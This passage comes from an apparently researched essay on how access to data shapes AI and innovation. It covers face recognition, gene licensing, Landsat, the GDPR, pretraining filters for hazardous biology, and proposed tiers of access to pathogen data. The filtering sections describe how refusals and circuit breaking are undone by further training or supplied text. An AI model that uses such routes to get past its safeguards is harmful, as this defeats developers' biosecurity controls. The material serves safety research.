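effect = (change after a data-rich contract) − (change after a data-scarce contract) = 7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 programs

The extra 1.9 programs are an increase of about 20% over what the companies had released before. Software for government customers rose by 2.9 programs, or 52%. More data was associated with more products of both kinds, especially the kind that police forces buy.

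Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital. But after the team adjusted for fixed differences between companies, they had not been releasing software any faster than the others before their contracts. The result also held when the team excluded Beijing and Shanghai, excluded contracts from a company's home province, and adjusted for the size of each contract and the wealth of the area.

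The main weakness is that Beraja and colleagues inferred what data a company received from the number of cameras instead of observing it directly. Cities with many cameras also have more demand for surveillance software, which could explain much of the rise in government products. That demand explains the rise in products for shops less well, although the program that sorted software by customer was right only about 72% of the time. Beraja and colleagues also counted products without measuring their accuracy.

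### What restrictions changed in the West

Western developers got most of their face images from the web. In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts published a face recognition test built from about 13,000 news photographs. Facebook came close to human accuracy on it in 2014, after training a network called DeepFace on 4.4 million pictures of its users. Microsoft released about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people in 2016 and withdrew them three years later, but others had already copied them.

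Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, six years before Facebook's DeepFace. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of a person's face, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. It had little visible effect until the lawsuits began. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one, and in 2021 it switched off the feature that recognised people in photographs.

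Clearview AI's case shows what the law could and couldn't restrict. A face recognition service needs one collection of pictures to train a network to tell faces apart, and another to search for a match when a customer submits a photograph. Clearview's great advantage was the second collection, which held over 3 billion pictures scraped from the web by early 2020.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide, or to the Illinois police for five years. Police elsewhere could still buy access. Several European regulators fined the company and ordered it to delete their residents' pictures, but its collection kept growing and later passed 50 billion pictures, by Clearview's own count.

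The restrictions changed who could use face recognition, and for what, more than whether it worked. Clearview scored near the top of US government accuracy tests in 2021, during the Illinois lawsuit. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog in Illinois, and Google's doorbells don't recognise familiar faces there, though the dog and the doorbell feature both work in neighbouring states.

This history has no comparison group, so it can't show how good Western systems would have become without the law. But it suggests that police video isn't essential to accurate face recognition. The Chinese study is compatible with that, since it measured how much companies already in the business benefited from having more police data.

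### Genes under Celera's terms

Genetics provides stronger evidence on restricted access. In the late 1990s two groups were racing to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical units in our DNA. The public Human Genome Project put its results online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 under a contract that let academics use the data freely for non-commercial research but required anyone with a commercial use to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. The terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and it had sequenced all of them by 2003.

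Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, asked whether scientists did less with the 1,682 genes that Celera had held. Comparing them with other genes sequenced in the same year could be biased, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less promising from the start. Williams added two comparisons that avoid this problem.

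| Comparison | Scientific papers | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Celera genes and other genes sequenced in 2001 | 1.2 per gene by 2009, against 2.1 | 3.0% had a diagnostic test, against 5.4% |
| The same genes before and after they became public | 0.11 fewer per year under Celera's terms, about 45% of the average | Chance of a known link to a disease or other trait was 8.3 percentage points lower |
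| Celera genes made public in 2002 and in 2003 | The later group fell behind in 2002, then caught up | Knowledge of the later group stayed about a year behind |

The last comparison is the most convincing because earlier research on the genes didn't predict which of them would become public first. Scientists soon published at the same rate on both groups, but the group released later never made up for the year of research it had lost. Across the tests, Williams estimates a 20% to 30% loss in later research and products.

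One reason Celera's restriction did so much damage, even though everyone knew it was temporary and academics had free access, may be when companies negotiated licences. Economic theory suggests that a company should agree on a licence before it spends money developing a test, while it can still walk away. But Celera's customers usually seem to have negotiated afterwards, when they had much more to lose. A developer that trains a model first and seeks a licence later is in a similarly weak position.

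Some of the effect may have come from patents rather than the data contract, because Celera was also applying for patents on its genes and scientists may have avoided those genes for that reason. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003 after Celera began competing with it, and earlier access to the whole genome may have been worth more than the research lost on 6% of the genes.

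### Satellite pictures and gold

In the reverse case, a government gives away data that companies had lacked. NASA's Landsat satellites began photographing the Earth in 1972. They were supposed to cover all of it, but cloud and technical failures delayed usable pictures of some regions by up to a decade compared with others. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, treated those delays as a natural experiment and compared gold discoveries in regions with and without pictures, using a hand-collected list of major finds from 1950 to 1990.

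Companies were almost twice as likely to report a discovery in a region once the satellites had mapped it. Small firms gained the most, with their share of discoveries rising from about one in ten to about one in four in the mapped regions. Large firms could often pay for aerial surveys, which many small firms could not afford.

Cloudy regions can differ from clear ones in other ways, as rainforest is harder to explore than desert. Nagaraj therefore compared each region with its own past, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between regions. The results would still be biased if exploration in clear, dry regions had been about to increase anyway, but exploration had followed similar trends in cloudy and clear regions before the pictures arrived.

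The pictures' effect was almost three times as strong in places with secure property rights and clear regulations. Where institutions were poor, the pictures helped only large firms find more gold.

In a related study, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan looked at scientists instead of mining companies. When Landsat data became easier to get, researchers produced more and better work with it, on a wider range of subjects. Scientists with few resources were especially likely to enter the field.

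### Data protection and the direction of AI research

These studies mostly measure how much people invented. To find out whether access changes the *kind* of AI people develop, researchers have looked at the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent, and to specify a purpose in advance. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

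The law led European companies to store and process less data, according to a US National Bureau of Economic Research study reported in Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry*.

In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by whether the invention needed a lot of data or was designed to use little. After the GDPR, applicants that did much of their business in the EU filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, compared with applicants that did less business there. For applicants based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5, according to figures quoted in Adi Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*.

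This is the most direct evidence that a restriction on data can change the direction of AI research. The shift also ran against the trend of the 2010s, when patenting moved strongly towards methods that need more data. But the shift was small, and patents are a rough guide to what people build. The figures stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they don't measure how the law has affected large language models.

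Frey and colleagues also found that the law appeared to reduce AI patenting across the EU and strengthen established companies. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) compared 48 countries in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* and estimated that those covered by the law produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than they would have without it.

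That estimate is somewhat suspect because it measures the effect from 2011, when the EU announced its plans, seven years before companies had to comply. Deep learning took off in 2012, with much of the investment outside Europe, and the resulting gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of privacy law. Yoon and colleagues report that the effect also appears when they measure from 2016 or 2018, but the boom was still going on then, so those dates don't remove the problem.

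In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects but concluded that the law was doing significant harm to innovation in Europe. They also warn that several widely discussed papers have serious flaws. One of the better studies covers German companies up to 2020. Their total innovation didn't fall, but they earned slightly more from improvements to existing kinds of product and slightly less from products that were new to the market. In a 2024 survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 52% of companies said the law obstructed their use of AI. In a survey by the research institute ZEW, 24% of companies in the information economy said the same. Businesses have a reason to complain about regulation, and the gap between the surveys suggests that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.

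Drug research shows a similar decline. Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) quotes a study in which companies that had relied more on European trial sites started fewer clinical trials and enrolled fewer patients after GDPR. The drop in their totals suggests that they did not simply move their trials to other continents.

### Can public datasets steer research?

If access to data affects what people invent, a government might favour some uses of AI by paying for the data they need. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to let researchers train models on the government's scientific datasets using the national laboratories' supercomputers. The order lists priority fields, including nuclear fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The National Academies have also argued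 for public funding of shared biological data.

Such programmes would probably produce more research in the chosen fields, but it is much less clear that they would draw effort away from anything else. Suppose a new dataset doubles the number of people using AI to study fusion from ten to twenty. If the newcomers would otherwise have worked on advertising, the dataset has redirected them. But if they are new graduates whom a university hired because the data existed, it has added to the total number of researchers without reducing advertising research.

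The studies of genes and gold can't distinguish between these possibilities. If a scientist drops a paper on a Celera gene to write one on a public gene, the gap between the two genes grows by two papers, although the total hasn't changed. So part of the 20% to 30% loss may be a transfer. Likewise, a gold company that sent its geologists to a newly mapped region may have taken them from an unmapped one. This is a flaw in the evidence for a government concerned with total research, but it is encouraging for one that wants to steer research, because steering means moving work from one subject to another.

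Where researchers checked whether gains in one area came with losses in another, opening data mostly added work. The Chinese companies released more commercial software and more government software. Better access to Landsat data brought new people into the field. After ImageNet, research on neural networks grew without shrinking the work on rival methods. The clearest sign of a shift comes from the European patents, where a restriction on data caused one kind of AI research to rise as another fell.

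Funders also have little control over what people do with open data. NASA designed Landsat with farming in mind, and mining companies used it to find gold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that crystallographers had added to the Protein Data Bank for other purposes. A government that pays for biological data will help people with purposes it never considered, some of them harmful, so proposals to fund such data often include limits on data about dangerous pathogens.

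There is better evidence that access to data changes who invents than that it changes what they invent. Free satellite images helped small mining firms and poorly funded scientists most, and in the European patent study, restrictions favoured established companies. A public dataset may therefore bring newcomers into a field more dependably than it draws existing researchers from other fields.

As it stands, the Genesis Mission won't show whether opening data changes what gets invented. It supplies computing power as well as data, so if fusion research grows, nobody will be able to tell which was responsible. The Department of Energy could find out by opening comparable datasets in a random order, much as cloud cover made the timing of usable Landsat images close to random, and by recording what each dataset's users were working on before.

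## Does removing dangerous material from training data remove the ability?

A government that funds open biological data may still want to keep some of it out of AI models. A developer can do that by data filtering, removing chosen material from the training set before training begins. The aim here is to remove an ability from the model, whereas developers who filter out opted-out or copyrighted text hope the model will perform just as well without it.

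The usual approach is to train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and people regularly find ways around the refusals. The problem is worst for open-weight models, since anyone can download one and train it further.

### How filtering works

Most filtering experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer defines the unwanted topic.
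2. People or a strong language model label some examples of text that belongs to the topic and text that doesn't.
3. A cheap program, such as a word list or a small model trained on those examples, scores every document in the training set.
4. The developer chooses a threshold and removes the documents that score above it.
5. The developer trains one model on what remains and an otherwise identical one on the full set.
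6. Both models take tests on the unwanted topic and on ordinary subjects.

The program in step 3 can miss harmful documents and remove useful ones. Lowering the threshold means it misses fewer harmful documents but removes more useful ones. Because harmful documents are rare, even an accurate program removes a lot of useful text. Suppose one document in 1,000 is harmful, and the program catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a billion documents, it would miss 50,000 harmful ones and discard about 10 million harmless ones.

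Some documents are both harmful and useful, so no filtering threshold can remove all the harmful material and keep all the useful material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that knowledge about pathogens can help develop both vaccines and weapons.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

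The main filter was a word list. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents used for most of the training and 9.36% of those used in a final stage with more scientific text. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared almost half of them, so the word list alone was probably discarding a lot of harmless science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

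The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Someone who knew no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. That was close to the roughly 50% at which the team had stopped training its unfiltered model, so they made two stricter versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the rest.

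The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each answer separately. On the stricter multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking. That method scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense and of subjects outside biology.

Filtering's main advantage was that it made the missing material hard to teach later. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times what models with only post-training safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

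O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. They think finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and apply facts they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking weakened this ability, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination worked when the team both trained a model further and supplied the text.

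One failed experiment suggests that the tests measure something besides knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of the sensitive documents, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. False biology can't have taught the models correct answers, so the researchers suspect that it made them familiar enough with the subject's language to guess better.

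### Anthropic's narrower filter

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew:

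(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The model showed no significant loss on ordinary exam subjects, prose or code. But it kept two thirds of its measured knowledge of the dangerous material, and it had known little to begin with. A lower threshold would have removed more, but it would also have caused losses elsewhere, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in tests but fail on real training data. They compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models, and the best was a large model following written instructions. Running it on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used it only to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. With this check added, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data. They suspect that real web pages differ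 too much from the test documents.

O'Brien's team removed whole areas of biology, while Anthropic targeted harmful passages, which may be why Anthropic's effect was smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. But the two experiments used different models and questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

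### Removing single tokens

A document about cheese or hydroponics may contain one sentence about disease. Filtering by document means either discarding the whole document or keeping that sentence. Stray sentences like this can affect what a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of the English documents it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve ability in biology, the most closely related field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The training program then hid those tokens from the model and did not train it to predict them.

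The largest model trained on data filtered by token predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. With filtering by document, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in other subjects. When asked about health, it produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

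The factor of 7,000 applies to prediction error on medical articles. The methods differed much less on the two medical exams, where both kinds of filtering lowered scores to near chance.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse health questions, although developers have worried that a model that has never seen a topic can't learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it refused few ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

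The method depends heavily on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. Removing far more text could compensate for the errors, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

### Larger tests in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the training data, as well as code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as model size increased, while the gap on other subjects stayed small.

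Roland and colleagues offer an explanation. A small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning how English works, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology.

They also tested filtering when a developer has labels for only half the data and treats the rest as harmless. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as a normal model 85% of the way through training. So much unlabelled material got through that filtering had little effect.

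The proposed alternative to discarding the material is to train the model so that text on a sensitive subject mainly adjusts a small separate part of the network, which the developer can later remove. The developer could also keep that part for approved users, such as vaccine researchers, without training a second model. With half the labels missing, the figure fell from 85% to 60%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

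In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) are less encouraging about filtering on its own. They removed the most medical fifth of a web dataset, then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared this with a method they call suppression, which filters the data and also interrupts training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

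| Parameters | Medical tokens needed after filtering | Medical tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far less than the 300 million that O'Brien's models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which lowers its prediction error, without learning enough facts to pass an exam. Claims that filtering resists later training therefore depend a good deal on the test used.

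### Biological models

Some models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Their developers usually publish the weights, and several have relied on filtering the training data as the main safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent examples. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. The model became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but lost little on other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. How much ability Evo 2 lost is unknown, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

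To get a proper comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of an older protein model, ESM-2, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worsened the models' predictions for viral proteins but barely changed those for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins again grew as the models got larger. With increasing size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

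When the team removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models' performance on the remaining groups hardly changed. The models had apparently learned about each group mainly from its own sequences and could infer little about a missing group from the others. By that measure, predicting viral proteins depends heavily on having data from the relevant group.

Most of the loss on the mutation tests came from one family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to the loss on other families. The tests also measure predictive skill, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. Later training can restore almost all of the lost performance, so the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

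### Facts, skills and tendencies

These experiments mostly tested whether models could recall facts or predict text. They show that filtering can remove much specialised knowledge with little effect on performance in unrelated subjects. They are much weaker evidence that filtering removes abilities a model can reach by reasoning.

Filtering should work best when an ability depends on facts discovered by experiment, because a model that has never seen the measurements can't easily deduce them. It should work less well for finding flaws in computer programs, which mostly takes skill at reading code. A developer who removed the code from the training data would also lose a useful programming assistant. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well their models predicted such papers, not whether the models could break into computer systems. The mathematical proofs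 of 2026 suggest how far a model can get beyond its training documents when it can reason at length and check its work.

A model might also piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that each contain part of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question and cites research in which language models inferred general facts from scattered clues.

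Filtering works least well against tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into abusive output. A model needs no rare facts to write an insult, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. Image generators show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model whose training data contained no pictures labelled unsafe by a safety program still produced unsafe pictures in 16.6% of tests. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%.

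### Larger models and web search

Filtering had more effect on larger models in the experiments with medical text, sensitive papers and viral proteins. If that trend continued, filtering would work best on the largest models, where it matters most. But the largest model in those experiments had 5 billion parameters, and O'Brien's models, with 6.9 billion, were weaker than other open models of their size. All of them were far less capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert score on its written biology tests.

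Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter or that a user supplies. In the illustration above, the filter caught 95% of the harmful documents but missed 50,000. Those might be enough for a much more capable model to learn the skill, even if a small model would learn little from them.

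Web search weakens filtering in a more predictable way, since O'Brien's filtered models could use whatever text they received. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can get a model to search for something could also search for it directly, so the model adds little. That is fair for simple facts, but less convincing when the model can find dozens of technical papers, explain them and combine them into a plan, which is help that a person without training would otherwise lack.

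A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for such requests. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would make this easier, because a model that lacked the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, giving the company's monitoring programs more to detect. A company can't monitor an open-weight model that other people run on their own computers.

The text that filtering removes may also become more valuable to developers. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found signs that filters for low-quality text become less useful when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Mohri did not study safety filters, but a developer short of text will be more reluctant to throw away 8% of it.

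### When only some developers filter

A filter affects only one developer's model, and people who want the missing ability can use another. If five companies publish equally capable open-weight models and four of them filter sensitive biology out of their training data, anyone can still download the fifth. The four filters would help only if the fifth model were weaker or harder to obtain. Text generated by an unfiltered model could also end up in the next training set of a developer that filters, much as answers from OpenAI's models reached DeepSeek's training data through public web pages.

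It is hard to tell which developers filter dangerous material from their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the big companies could all do this but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that no company that mentions filtering had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* adds that open-source developers have published little about filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for a model released that November, describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

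Filtering a shared dataset would affect many developers at once, including some who would never have filtered the data themselves. But Common Crawl's archive is public, so a developer who wanted the missing pages could get them there. *Position*, an August 2026 paper on how safety methods could serve censors, also warns that whoever filters a public dataset shapes other companies' models without those companies knowing. It cites evidence that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available in that script.

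## Could restricting access to data delay a dangerous capability?

A developer who filters dangerous material out of a training set can't stop anyone else from downloading the same material. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control certain data before publication. More than 100 researchers have endorsed treating a small part of biological data much like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

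### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest version of the idea. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much they expect the data to help an AI model gain an ability that could contribute to a pandemic. The names resemble those of the biosafety levels for laboratories handling live pathogens, but the two scales don't correspond.

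| Level | Who may use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| BDL-3 | Users with approval for a particular purpose | The same, plus a secure research environment and decoy records that expose intruders |
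| BDL-4 | Users who have passed screening in advance | The same, plus the closest monitoring |

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped design the levels, guessed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99% of biological data would stay in BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most. Nobody keeps a register of such datasets, so there are no figures to check this against. The 99% figure is also a poor measure of the burden on virologists, who may need the remaining 1% more than any other data.

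The rules would apply only to newly created data. Jaime Yassif, in a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains that removing pathogen data already online would probably fail and could harm the public health systems that rely on them. Most of the data needed to train future biological models don't exist yet, so the rules could still cover much of what those models will need.

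Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. Unlike most earlier American rules on risky research, these would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. The board would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

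### Bringing the code to the data

At the upper levels, the proposal relies on secure research environments, which let people analyse data without receiving a copy. OpenSAFELY, which researchers in England have used to study patients' health records since 2020, is one example. A project in such an environment would work roughly like this:

1. The host checks the researcher and the purpose of the project, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement.
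2. The researcher sends a program to the host's computers, which accept no incoming internet traffic.
3. The program runs on the data there, and a log records what it did.
4. A reviewer checks the results and releases only those that give away nothing private or dangerous.

If the program trains an AI model, that model is also a risk, because it may be able to do what the rules were meant to prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. The host would also have to monitor the outputs of these models to prevent distillation.

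This works for ordinary statistics in existing environments, but it hasn't been shown to work for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests the US national laboratories as hosts because they already have supercomputers and secure storage. Small laboratories couldn't afford to build such an environment, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one.

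### The case against

The National Academies reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. Their main objection is that nobody can identify the risky data in advance, because it is hard to tell which features of the training data led a neural network to a particular prediction. Withholding data would also have to stop a model from predicting what makes a virus more harmful, yet leave it able to predict what makes one harmless enough to carry a vaccine. The same measurements help with both predictions.

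If nobody can draw up that list, the only option is to withhold whole areas of data. The National Academies think this would mainly hold back legitimate research, because the strongest AI models are trained first on very large general datasets and specialised later. They want governments to treat good biological data as a strategic asset and publish more of it.

Other critics doubt that withholding data would work. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who point out that people often design biological molecules using unrelated or widely available data. It also cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

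Bloomfield and colleagues partly concede this. They base their levels on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a pathogen does, because cells and animals are too complicated for anyone to work out its behaviour from its genetic sequence alone. But several existing models predict how well a virus will thrive using only sequences, and a huge number of sequences are already public. The team says the framework will need revising if models can learn enough from these.

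These objections can't both hold at full strength for the same data. If strong models need all the available data, withholding some of it would weaken a dangerous model, and the National Academies' complaint is about the performance legitimate developers would also lose. If models can infer what is missing, withholding data fails as a safeguard, but legitimate developers lose less performance. The proposal does worst between these cases, when attackers can infer enough from public data but vaccine researchers, who need more precision, spend months waiting for approval.

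The experiments in which developers left viruses out of the training data offer some support to both sides. The filtered models did not simply make up for the missing data, but the developers had removed whole groups of viruses, the broad exclusion that the National Academies said would be necessary.

The proposal's supporters respond better to the concern about hindering useful research than to the concern about identifying which data to restrict. Under managed access, an approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues add that common standards for restricted data might make the data more useful, and that the alternative to a planned system may be a hurried ban after something goes wrong. On identification, they say their categories are hypotheses that need testing and that the board should turn them into objective definitions, but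 the National Academies doubt that such definitions can exist.

### Would the outbreak exemption work?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post sympathetic to the proposal, considers how the exemption would have worked at the start of that pandemic. A researcher shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. An expert panel would have had to decide in January whether to lift the restrictions, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met.

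An automatic trigger could solve that problem. Restrictions might lapse as soon as a country confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, unless the board voted to keep them.

Research that has to happen years before an outbreak is a harder problem. Pannu points out that scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines quickly because earlier work on the original SARS virus had shown them which protein to target. An exemption that starts with the outbreak can't make up for studies that nobody did because getting access was too much trouble. The loss could be substantial, since Celera's restrictions on gene data reduced later research even though academics could use the data for free.

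### What governments and databases have done

By late 2026, US policy focused more on risky experiments than on data. On 20 July, the White House approved a policy on high-risk biology to replace one from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November.

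The federal policy on gain-of-function research keeps some data from being produced by stopping the experiments that would generate them. But it applies only to federally supported research, though a working group will consider privately funded work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's definitions are broad enough to impede preparation for future outbreaks.

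Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for biology done with AI, the same policy only sets up a group of officials to monitor developments. The government has also designed a system for screening synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can catch customers trying to buy parts of a dangerous pathogen. The system covers only federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

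Meanwhile, the government is under pressure to make biological data easier to get. The Genesis Mission is one source of this pressure. Another is *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, in which NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology, proposes a single point of entry through which researchers could find high-quality data. Easier access and restrictions are compatible in principle, since a single point of entry is also a convenient place to check who is requesting data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) calls federal biological data "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and proposes one set of tiered access rules for all the agencies.

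Most database owners wrote their access rules for reasons other than delaying dangerous capabilities. GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, lets anyone download its public records without an account. GISAID, which collects influenza and coronavirus sequences, makes users identify themselves and accept its terms, but mainly so that contributing countries get credit for their sequences. Its approach resembles BDL-1, and thousands of scientists tolerate it.

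Until there is official guidance, AI developers have to decide for themselves what data to leave out. Pannu told Axios that some exclude viral data based on their "best guess" about which data are dangerous.

### Bombs, bird flu and human genomes

Governments have tried to control scientific information before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

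Secrecy about the design of the bomb delayed other countries by only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had passed on the American design. Britain tested its own in 1952, although the act had cut its scientists off from a project they had worked on. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began paying young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible.

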